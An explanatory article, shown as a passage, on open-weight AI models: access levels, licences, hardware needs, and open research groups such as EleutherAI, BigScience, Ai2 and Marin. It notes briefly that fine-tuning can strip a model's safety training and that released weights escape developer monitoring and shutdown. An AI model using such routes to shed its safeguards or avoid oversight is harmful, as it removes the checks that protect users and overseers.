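# Open AI research communities and the debate over releasing powerful models

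## What it means to release a model's weights

Open AI research communities are volunteer groups, non-profit laboratories and companies that build AI models and publish them for anyone to download. Many hope to build general AI, which could do most of the intellectual work a person can. They mainly publish a model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and change the model without the developer's help. Supporters of release expect it to spread knowledge and bargaining power beyond a few rich companies, while critics expect it to also spread dangerous abilities permanently. Both expectations depend on technical and legal facts about what a developer hands over and what it keeps.

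### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes data through many layers of simple processing units. A weight is a number that records the strength of the connection between two units. "Parameter" means nearly the same thing, and people usually give a model's size in parameters. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, in Scientific American, compares the weights to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm turns until the model can predict text.

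The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set a model's weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a smaller set of examples, such as radiological images or answers that human raters have scored. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

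Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, continuing the training from where the developer stopped, for whatever purpose they choose. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but someone who downloads the weights pays only for the extra training.

A related technique, distillation, trains one model (the "student") on the outputs of another, usually larger one (the "teacher"). The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned smaller models on step-by-step solutions generated by its R1 model. Distillation requires only the teacher's outputs, so the teacher can also be a closed model. Some developers therefore forbid customers, in their terms, from training other models on the outputs.

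People who use a closed model send text to the developer's computers and get text back, either in an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the requests. They cannot examine the model's internal workings or keep a version that the developer retires, and they can alter the model only as far as the developer's fine-tuning service allows. The developer may also run filters on its servers that check requests and answers. A downloaded model comes without those filters and has only the safeguards that were trained into its weights.

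### From closed to fully open

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. At the first, a company keeps the model to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. Hosted access lets the public use a model through one application, as with the image generator Midjourney. API access lets outside programmers build a model such as Anthropic's Claude 4 into their own products. A fourth level adds fine-tuning on the developer's machines, which OpenAI allowed with GPT-5. At all four levels, the developer holds the only copy of the weights. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, but the training data and code stay private. BigScience, a research collaboration, published the weights, data and code of its model BLOOM under a licence that forbids certain uses. A fully open model comes with all of those materials and no such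 restriction.

People often call every downloadable model "open source", and much of the dispute over the term concerns training data. A programmer needs the source code to understand and change ordinary software. With a model's weights, a person can change its behaviour but learn little about where that behaviour came from. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose provenance outsiders cannot fully examine.

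The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, adopted a definition of open source AI in 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer has to supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the definition calls "data information". As a compromise, the developer may withhold data that it cannot share, but must describe all the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system", and must list which data is publicly available or for sale and where to get it. A model whose developer publishes only the weights does not meet the definition, however permissive the licence.

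*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), which came out of the Linux Foundation's AI work, distinguishes completeness, meaning how much of the work the developer publishes, from openness, meaning whether the licences leave people free to use it. People tend to conflate the two when they call a model "open". The framework lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes, each including everything in the class before it.

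| Class | What the developer publishes | What outsiders can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model design, final weights, technical report, test results, short descriptions of the model and its data | Use, modify and redistribute the model |
| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and testing, and the test data | Check the developer's claims and debug the model |
| I, Open Science | Also the training data, the code that prepared it, weights from intermediate stages, and a full research paper | Follow and reproduce the training from start to finish |

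A release does not qualify for a class if any component that class requires has a restrictive licence. White and colleagues count GPT-J, from the volunteer group EleutherAI, as open because it has a standard open-source licence. They class BLOOM as "source-available" because of its use restrictions, although Bengio and colleagues place it one step short of fully open.

The two standards also disagree. A Class III release needs no training code, so a developer can earn the label "Open Model" with a model that the Open Source Initiative would reject. Class I is stricter than the Initiative about data, because it requires the datasets themselves, while the Initiative accepts a thorough description. A reader can't tell from the word "open" in a press release which materials came with the weights, or on what terms.

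### What the licences allow

Most popular models carry permissive licences, which let anyone use, change and sell the work on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. The best known, MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in January 2026. It found permissive licences on 61.4% of them, including 223 models under Apache and 63 under MIT.

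Other developers write their own licence terms, often with competitors in mind. The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a Chinese model from July 2026, gives broad rights to use, modify and sell the model. But a company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Willison (2026) notes that the licence for the previous model, K2, had only the display requirement, and that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" and avoids "open source".

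Other licences restrict what any user, large or small, may do with a model. BLOOM has a responsible AI licence (RAIL), one of a family of licences that prohibit uses such as surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). Meta's Llama licence also incorporates a list of banned uses. Chae and colleagues found custom licences of this sort on 17.8% of the 500 models. All these licences conflict with the Open Source Initiative's first freedom, use for any purpose.

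It is doubtful how far any of these terms are legally binding. Software licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author, and no court has settled whether weights produced by an algorithm qualify. Chae and colleagues point out that even where the terms are valid, the developer usually has no practical way to detect a breach. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an audit of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, found that in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers had dropped restrictive clauses by putting the result under a permissive licence. A licence can influence a company that has lawyers and a public product, but it is unlikely to stop a criminal.

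White and colleagues raise a different objection, that weights are data and software licences fit them badly. The Linux Foundation (2026) responded to this mismatch in May 2026 with OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models. The chipmaker Nvidia plans to adopt it for several model families.

### Five properties of open weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five properties that distinguish models with downloadable weights from closed ones. It derives both the benefits and the risks of release from these properties, and people on all sides of the debate have since used the list.

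Releasing a model's weights gives more people access to it, and attempts to limit that access tend to fail. Meta intended its first LLaMA model, released in early 2023, for approved researchers, but copies were soon circulating publicly. People who can download a model may still lack the skill or computing power to use it.

Users can also customise an open model more than a closed one. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune them, prune them (delete the ones that matter least) or store them at lower precision to save memory. Closed developers offer some fine-tuning, but Kapoor and colleagues describe it as more expensive and restrictive. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, a weakness that closed models share to some degree when their developers allow fine-tuning.

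Local use lets a hospital or bank run the model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the hobbyist Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that members also valued control over where the model runs, where their data goes and whether the service stays stable. Some sought out models because they could remove the safety training, which they regarded as paternalism.

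Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. The developer can ask Hugging Face to take the files down, which will stop many casual users, but existing copies remain and people can pass them on directly. This permanence is useful for science because researchers can repeat an experiment years later on the same model, whereas closed developers regularly retire theirs. It also preserves mistakes, because a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

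The developer also cannot monitor or moderate use. The provider of a closed model can look for patterns of abuse and block an account. When people run a model on their own computers or on rented ones, its developer by default cannot see what they do with it. Kapoor and colleagues allow a partial exception for companies that host particular models for paying customers, because those companies know which model they are serving and could cooperate with its developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, adds that marks identifying AI-made text or images cannot be enforced, because whoever runs the model can remove them.

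### A decision that goes one way

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward. Tse and colleagues call this asymmetry a defining feature of managing open-weight risk. Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer who releases a model's weights loses the power to update safety filters, revoke access, watch how people use the model, and shut it down.

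A company that keeps a model's weights private out of excessive caution can publish them later, but one that publishes them and then learns that the model gives real help with some serious crime cannot take them back. That is a strong reason to test models before release. Waiting still has a downside, because people go without a model they could have used in the meantime, and many models have no dangerous ability to discover.

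A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still choose whether to release them, but only as long as nobody steals them. A thief who copied the weights would have them permanently, like anyone who downloads released weights, and could remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

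### Who can run what

The right to download a model is worth little without a machine that can hold it. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights should fit in the fast memory attached to the chips, and the amount they need is a simple product:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly publish weights at two bytes (16 bits) each. Quantisation, which rounds weights to fewer digits, reduces that to one byte or half a byte.

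Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and the project's public page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, offers it in 16-bit and 8-bit versions. NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory and comes in servers of up to eight, so a full server has 8 × 141 = 1,128 GB. That is enough for the 8-bit version, which needs about 744 GB at one byte per parameter, but not for the 16-bit version, which needs 1,488 GB at two bytes per parameter.

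| Model | Parameters | Bytes each | Memory for weights | Hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mid-sized model | 30 billion | 0.5 | 15 GB | A good laptop |
| The same model | 30 billion | 2 | 60 GB | One H200 chip |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 0.5 | 372 GB | One eight-chip server, with ample room |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1 | 744 GB | One eight-chip server |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 2 | 1,488 GB | Two such servers |
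| Kimi K3, as published | 2.8 trillion | about 0.56 | 1,560 GB | Two such servers |

A running model needs the spare memory to store intermediate results for the text it is working on, and these grow with the text's length. *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*, a half-byte version of the model, can handle a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once on a single H200 server. The one-byte version can handle about half that on the same machine. The smaller version showed no loss of quality on its publishers' tests of reasoning, long documents and tool use.

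GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token. This reduces the computation but not the memory needed, since the next token may require different parameters.

Few individuals own an eight-chip server, so most people who use the largest open-weight models rent them by the token. When Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026, seven providers were already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most of them charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, as Willison recorded. Customers can switch providers, but they still send their data to someone else's computer. Retraining all of a model's weights takes considerably more memory than running it, because the training software must store several extra numbers for each weight.

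## How volunteer and non-profit communities build general AI in public

Some volunteer groups and non-profit laboratories make more of their work public than companies that publish only a model's weights. Outsiders can read their discussions or training data, join experiments, and occasionally influence what they release. These groups have had trouble keeping people, because someone who learns to train large models there can earn far more at a closed lab.

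### Open projects before language models

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", launched OpenCog as an open-source software project in 2008. Its developers did not expect a single neural network to be enough, so they built the AtomSpace, a shared store of concepts and the links between them, and had several programs work on it at once. One program reasoned with uncertain facts, another evolved small programs to fit data, and a third allotted computing time to the items that seemed most useful. They hoped each program would help where another got stuck. Contributors tried the system on virtual animals, robots and genetic data, but it never came close to general intelligence.

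In 2017 Goertzel co-founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace where developers can sell AI services for a cryptocurrency. It raised about $36 million by selling the currency. In 2024 it merged the currency with those of two other projects to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, but one of them, Ocean Protocol, left in October 2025. SingularityNET has also backed Hyperon, a rewrite of OpenCog around a new programming language, MeTTa. The developers released an early test version of Hyperon in 2024. At the start of 2026 it was still research software and had not matched large language models in general ability.

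OpenCog's contributors could make progress with code and ordinary computers, but a language model gets its abilities from training, which takes an enormous dataset and a lot of time on expensive chips. A community that wants to build one has to obtain both, and whoever supplies them may attach conditions.

### EleutherAI's open answer to GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI let only selected people use its new language model, GPT-3. That July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a server on Discord, a chat service, for people who wanted to build and publish an equivalent model. They first called the group LibreAI, then renamed it EleutherAI, from the Greek word for liberty, after a thinly attended vote. The founders did not expect to get very far, according to the group's account of its first year (EleutherAI, 2021). Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other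 fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper by members about how the group worked.

EleutherAI's volunteers first needed training data. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, and members judged most of the raw text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, too poor to use. Over several months, they assembled the Pile, about 800 GB of text from varied sources, and published a paper on it on New Year's Day 2021. Many other groups later used the dataset. It included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, which its host took down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish rights organisation. EleutherAI's newer dataset, the Common Pile of 2025, contains only text that is openly licensed or in the public domain.

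Members regarded the first models, two versions of GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, as practice, so they left them in storage for months. When they released the weights in March 2021, the interest surprised them. GPT-J followed in June with 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest in size.

GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, took much longer. The cloud company CoreWeave had promised the chips in exchange for public thanks, a smaller distilled version and publication of the weights, but a worldwide shortage delayed them. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI describes an ambitious and improvised run. Members started training after a final check in which nobody objected. They had not arranged enough storage for the checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, so someone had to move files by hand, and the run crashed more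 than once because everyone forgot. They also left the live training charts public without announcing them, and an anonymous 4chan user was apparently the first to notice.

The group had planned to stop training after one pass through the Pile, about 300 billion tokens, but the model was still improving, so they continued to 400 billion. They released the weights on 9 February 2022, a week after CoreWeave and a partner began offering the model through their own hosted service. The model was then the largest language model that anyone could freely download.

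### Who joins, who decides and who gets the credit

EleutherAI has never had a formal membership. Anyone can join the server, offer to help, and read all but a few private channels for administration and moderation. Phang and colleagues describe how a project typically starts. A member gets interested in a question, often because of a newly published paper, and runs initial experiments alone. If others take an interest, the member recruits volunteers, opens a channel for the project and asks for a share of the group's computing power. Other members drop into the channel to follow progress and sometimes help fix a problem.

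Because people discuss the work in writing, newcomers can search the record and see how members reached a decision. Phang and colleagues also think the informal setting makes researchers more willing to share failed experiments, which rarely appear in journals. They report that some people with little background in computer science were leading projects within weeks. That evidence is anecdotal and comes from the group's own members, but the list of models and papers makes it credible.

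Volunteers received no pay, so authorship and reputation were their main rewards. Working in public put those at risk, since a better-funded laboratory could read about an idea on the server and publish it first. Members sometimes cited their own tweets to show that they had the idea first, and they wrote up smaller findings on the group's blog, but they decided to accept losing credit this way. They caused some of the delay in publishing themselves. The paper on VQGAN-CLIP, their popular method for generating images from text, came out about a year after the method itself.

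Contributors ran their own projects, while a few organisers handled moderation, sponsors and the choice of larger projects. The group released models because researchers outside the big companies, including safety researchers, needed large models to study. Leahy has insisted that it never had a policy of releasing everything. He says it would not have published a model more capable than any existing one while he led it, and members delayed or withheld some discoveries they considered risky. The group lacked the money and hardware to build a model that capable anyway, so the rule was never really tested.

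Individual discoveries were harder to control than finished models. Members could spend weeks deciding whether to release a model, but they could not review every message in a public chat before others read it. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the group relied on shared norms. Leahy came to favour more control, and his next organisation, the safety company Conjecture, keeps its models private by default and decides case by case what to publish.

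People concerned about AI risk disagreed over whether EleutherAI was helping. A grant-maker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds AI safety work, later recalled that the fund had turned down an application from Leahy because EleutherAI's work seemed mostly to be making AI more capable. Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at EleutherAI, took the opposite view in the group's second retrospective. She thought too many people in AI safety regarded open models and open publishing as harmful, and she valued EleutherAI for being more transparent than any other organisation in the field.

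### From volunteers to staff

After GPT-NeoX-20B came out, the group nearly fell apart. Leahy and Black had founded Conjecture, and Gao joined OpenAI, as did Ben Wang, the lead developer of GPT-J. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members who worked on images. Another member, Louis Castricato, started CarperAI to work on training models with human feedback. Those who remained did much of their research elsewhere, which gave others less reason to visit the server.

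Both Leahy and Stella Biderman, who became the group's new leader, blamed unpaid work. Leahy found that volunteers would not do the boring parts. Biderman observed that the group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute, with more than twenty regular contributors working full-time and Leahy on the board. It announced the change in early 2023, writing that few people could keep up advanced research on top of a forty-hour job.

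EleutherAI's money came partly from companies with an interest in open models. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists Stability AI, Hugging Face, the design company Canva, the investor Nat Friedman, and the chip-rental firms CoreWeave and Lambda. Foundations also gave grants, though they were wary after OpenAI's turn from non-profit to business. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that funders kept asking how they could know EleutherAI would not do the same (*How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, 2025). She had turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million if the lab gave up its non-profit status. The lab's annual budget at the time was under $3 million, and companies that poached its staff tripled or quadrupled their pay.

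EleutherAI's aims had also changed by then. At the end of 2022, its GPT-NeoX-20B was tied with two other models as the sixth-largest available for download, so researchers no longer depended on the group for access. It turned to studying how models learn, most visibly with Pythia, a set of models of different sizes released with their checkpoints. EleutherAI's website now lists three areas of work: open data and tools, the science of how models learn, and safety, including safeguards that still work after fine-tuning. The group has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators.

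Staff, volunteers and outside researchers still work together on EleutherAI's Discord server, but the community is less welcoming to beginners than it was in 2020. Its website now asks people who want to learn about AI research to mostly watch. They can instead apply to an annual programme of mentored research, which EleutherAI reviewed in a short retrospective in May 2026.

### BigScience and LAION

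BigScience was larger than EleutherAI and much more structured. Hugging Face started it in 2021 as a research workshop lasting about a year, and more than a thousand people signed up. They split into about 30 working groups, on topics ranging from data and model design to law and ethics. Phang and colleagues point out that participants talked in a Slack workspace that only invited members could read.

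Early on, BigScience participants agreed on an ethical charter to guide later choices, with values including openness, reproducibility, inclusivity and responsibility. In 2022 they finished training BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The model covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, a size EleutherAI had aimed for but never reached.

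The goals of openness and responsibility conflicted when BigScience chose a licence for BLOOM. EleutherAI had let people use GPT-J for anything, but BigScience chose a responsible AI licence that bans certain uses and requires anyone who shares a modified version to keep those bans. BigScience still documented BLOOM far more thoroughly than most companies document their models.

The workshop ended as planned, so nobody had to find money to keep it going. It also helped revive EleutherAI. Biderman and a colleague had taken part, and several people they met there, including the computer scientist Colin Raffel, became regular collaborators.

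LAION, a German non-profit that grew out of a volunteer group in 2021, is best known for its datasets. The largest, LAION-5B, contains links to more than five billion online images with their captions. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained the model on parts of it. LAION has a public Discord server, but Phang and colleagues found that its members did much of their research in private threads and on a separate private server until they were ready to show it.

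In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a version with 2,236 links removed. Outsiders could find the problem only because the dataset was public. For the same reason, LAION could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded, or undo the training of models that had used them.

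### The Allen Institute's OLMo models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a non-profit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. Its salaried researchers build OLMo, a series of fully open language models. They do most of their daily work in private, as a company would, but publish the training data, code and checkpoints along with the weights. In *Olmo 3*, its announcement of the November 2025 release, Ai2 calls this complete record the "model flow" and promises that users can trace the model back to its training data.

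Such a record requires a lot of storage. In August 2026, Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage on the platform to nearly two petabytes (two million gigabytes) and lifting the usual download speed limits for Ai2's files.

Ai2 had the same trouble as EleutherAI, despite having paid staff and a wealthy founder's backing. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in March 2026 to pursue research at the largest scale. Board chair Bill Hilf told the technology news site GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to ask whether philanthropic money was best spent trying to keep pace with companies that spend billions.

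By May, at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, including the core of the OLMo group, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen had planned before his death, had also switched from giving Ai2 an overall annual budget to considering individual proposals. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that this change contributed to the departures. The foundation said Ai2's work and mission had not changed.

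Nathan Lambert, who led much of the work on turning OLMo's base models into useful assistants, left Ai2 soon afterwards. In *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that the models had been influential despite being "far from the frontier in performance". Graduate students were building on them, and researchers could use them to investigate precise questions about training that they couldn't investigate with closed models. He also thought that fully open methods for turning base models into assistants were about as far behind as they had ever been, and falling further behind.

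Ai2 has kept publishing. In May, a five-year, $152 million programme with money from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia brought a new computing cluster into service. In October, Ai2 released a new version of its training software, built for large models that use only some of their parameters on each token. On 30 November, it introduced Olmicro, five small models for studying how abilities develop during training. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the 32 billion in the biggest OLMo 2 model. Small models suit this research, so their size alone does not mean Ai2 has given up on larger ones.

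### Marin, where the experiments are public

Marin, a project at Stanford University, publishes its work in progress. *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025), a post on Google's developer blog, presents it as an "open lab" that shares the whole scientific process behind a model. Kilaru manages products at Google, which has an interest in showing what people can build with its chips and software, and Hall leads Marin's engineering. Anyone may join Marin, which promises to document its mistakes in real time along with its code and data.

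An experiment at Marin begins as an issue, a numbered public page on the code-sharing website GitHub. The proposer must give enough background for an experienced outsider, state the problem and define what would count as finishing. The proposer then writes the experiment as code and submits it for review. Marin advises people to check on Discord whether anyone wants a change before they make it, and newcomers can ask for a reviewer there. Marin welcomes AI-written code, but not if an agent produced it in one attempt, since the maintainers could have done that themselves.

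Once an experiment is running, Marin's software records the settings, code version, data and measurements. *Selected Experiment Reports* links finished experiments to their original issues and run reports, usually with a conclusion of a sentence or less. For example, the conclusion on tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, reads "Llama3 tokenizer is the best."

Marin's training of a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025 shows what building in public looks like when a run goes wrong. The team opened issue 1295 for the main run and began with a design like that of Meta's Llama models. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, should fall during training, but it kept jumping up before recovering. Outsiders following the charts disagreed about what this meant, and some told the team that the run was doomed.

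Marin describes the repairs in a long retrospective. The team first limited how much training could change the weights at each step. Then, on a tip from Luca Soldaini of the OLMo team, they made the software skip any step with an unusually large change. The jumps became milder but continued, and after 80,000 steps they were out of control. The team rebuilt the internal records of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, in issue 1390 and tried a different optimiser in issue 1380, but each change calmed the run only briefly.

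The team now suspected the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on the others. For each pair of tokens, the model multiplies two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k, to get a score:

score = (q · k) / √d

where d is the length of each list. If the numbers in q and k grow during training, the scores grow too, and training can become unstable. A technique known as QK-Norm rescales q and k to a standard size before multiplying them, which keeps the scores in check. In issue 1395 the team moved the weights from step 80,000 into a design that was the same except for QK-Norm. The loss rose at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and stopped jumping.

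The team could have used QK-Norm from the start, but they admit to some "hubris" after a smaller model had trained smoothly without it. They also note that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama models without it, so other settings might have worked too. The experiment showed that the change rescued this run, but not that every large model needs it.

The team found a second mistake near the end, when the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They traced the low score to test questions that had got into the training data. Such leaks normally raise a model's score, but these questions were in a different format, and the model had become worse at the standard one. The team went back to step 160,000, replaced the mathematics data and fixed a fault in how they shuffled the text. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, though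 nobody can say how much each change contributed.

Marin's finished model averaged 65.2 across 19 tests, compared with 63.2 for OLMo 2 32B, which Marin calls the previous best open-source base model. Qwen 2.5 32B, for which Alibaba released the weights but not the training data, scored 68.1.

In a retrospective on its earlier 8-billion-parameter model, the Marin team explains that it did not know the best recipe at the outset and changed it along the way. More recently, the team has begun to publish forecasts, which prevents it from adjusting its predictions after seeing the results. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team publicly predicted a final loss of 2.252 before training a 129-billion-parameter model in spring 2026, and that the model did slightly better.

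### What each way of working gains and gives up

| Group | Who can take part | What outsiders can see of the work | Who decides on a release | What it offers beyond weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Anyone; now mainly people with research skills | Most discussion | Project leads and organisers | Data, code, checkpoints and a record of the discussion |
| BigScience | Invited participants | Little until publication | Working groups, guided by a charter | Documentation, and shared decisions on ethics and licensing |
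| LAION | Volunteers | Some discussion | Its core members | Datasets that outsiders can inspect |
| Ai2 | Mainly paid staff | Little until publication | The institute | Data, code, checkpoints and logs |
| Marin | Anyone, subject to code review | Proposals, live results and failures | The project's maintainers | The reasons for design choices, including failed attempts |

Volunteers can move very fast on small projects that excite them. In July 2021 OpenAI released some image-generating models after judging that they could draw only a fixed set of objects. Within six days, EleutherAI member Katherine Crowson had combined them with another OpenAI model to make pictures of almost anything a user described. OpenAI had missed that possibility, though outsiders do not know how it assessed the models. Large or tedious projects go more slowly. GPT-NeoX-20B took over a year, and one promising interpretability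 method at EleutherAI stalled when its developers got busy, until Belrose took it over. Paid teams also miss deadlines. Ai2 had hoped to release Olmo 3 by July 2025 but released it in November.

Every group relies on a few people. On most days a single person kept Marin's 32-billion-parameter run going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Good public records make such people easier to replace, because a successor can look up what they tried. But records don't stop people from leaving for higher pay, and EleutherAI and Ai2 have both lost leading researchers to companies that publish less of their work. Founders may also change their views on openness. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, led Conjecture until 2026 and now works for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*.

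Developing a model in public makes its release harder to control. Ai2 can finish a model, test it and then decide whether to publish, as a company can. By the time Marin finishes one, outsiders have already seen the recipe and intermediate results. The maintainers could still withhold the final weights, but a well-funded reader would know how to train something similar. This is a minor drawback for models well behind the frontier, but a group that got ahead of the companies would have to decide what to keep private before starting the experiment.

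## How open communities get computing power

An open group can cheaply get most of what it needs to train a language model. Researchers publish their methods, other groups share code and datasets, and some people will work for little or nothing. Chips are harder to get because somebody has to buy them and pay for their electricity.

Marin's newest model shows how far a well-supported open lab can get. It has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them on each token. The team finished pre-training it on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026, according to Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation in a training run:

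calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

For Marin this gives 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5 septillion calculations (a septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Our World in Data puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 940 septillion, more than 300 times as many.

Marin had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about 80 days. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Li's *欢迎进入AGI时代”！OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，10万GPU训练，网安能力首达“关键”级*. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, Marin's run would cost about $6 million. At the same price per calculation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run would cost over $2 billion. OpenAI may well pay less per calculation, and neither figure includes salaries or the experiments before the final run.

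### Chips from donors

Google lends its own AI chips, known as TPUs, to researchers through its TPU Research Cloud programme. EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo and GPT-J on them, then moved to Nvidia chips at CoreWeave for GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI members were unfamiliar with the network linking CoreWeave's machines and spent two weeks on trial and error before they were happy with the setup.

Marin also started on Google's chips, training its first model on 512 donated TPU cores. It began its 32-billion-parameter model on chips that Google could take back at any moment. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that one full-time employee could not look after a large run on such chips, especially once the loss began to jump. The team eventually moved the run to a more stable set of older TPUs. By then, Hall writes, Marin had done about as much as one person could with "whatever compute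 happened to be lying around". It joined Open Athena, a non-profit that now employs ten people to work on Marin full-time.

Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes how the chips for the model came from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The foundation buys computing time from CoreWeave and gives it to universities and non-profits. Cherney, reporting for Reuters in May 2026, found a filing that valued these gifts at $108.3 million so far. The same report notes that the purchases also support CoreWeave, whose chips come from Nvidia. To use the gift, Marin had to convert its whole training system from Google's chips to Nvidia's. Whatever else motivates the donations, Nvidia, like Google, benefits when researchers write software for its chips.

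The gift also came with a time limit, which influenced the model's design. The chips arrived in July and the team wanted the best possible model by December, so it set aside about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 as a reserve. Dial describes asking every week whether another week of speeding up the software would produce a better model than starting training immediately. The team also stayed close to designs it had already tested, because it would not have time to repeat a failed run.

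### Public supercomputers

Governments pay for supercomputers that scientists can apply to use. BigScience trained BLOOM on one of these, the French machine Jean Zay. French research bodies granted computing time worth an estimated €3 million, and the project used 384 Nvidia chips for about three and a half months in 2022.

A run of that size would not produce a model close to today's most capable ones. Public machines also serve climate scientists, physicists and many others, so a single project can rarely keep a large share of one for long. The grant suited a workshop with institutional partners and a planned end date, but a loose group of volunteers on Discord would have had more trouble applying.

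BLOOM's weights take up about 350 GB at two bytes each, too much for almost any participant's own computer. BigScience's *Petals* lets each volunteer load part of a model and connect to people who hold the other parts. It can generate up to six tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Running a model this way can work over a slow connection because the machines exchange fairly small intermediate results, but training requires them to exchange far more.

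### Training over slow connections

In ordinary large-scale training, many chips hold copies of the same model and process different examples. After each step, they average their proposed changes to the weights so that all the copies stay identical. Each weight has its own proposed change, so the chips have to exchange an amount of data about as large as the model.

Special cabling in data centres carries tens or hundreds of gigabytes per second. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put typical internet links between contributors at hundreds of megabits per second, which is hundreds or thousands of times slower.

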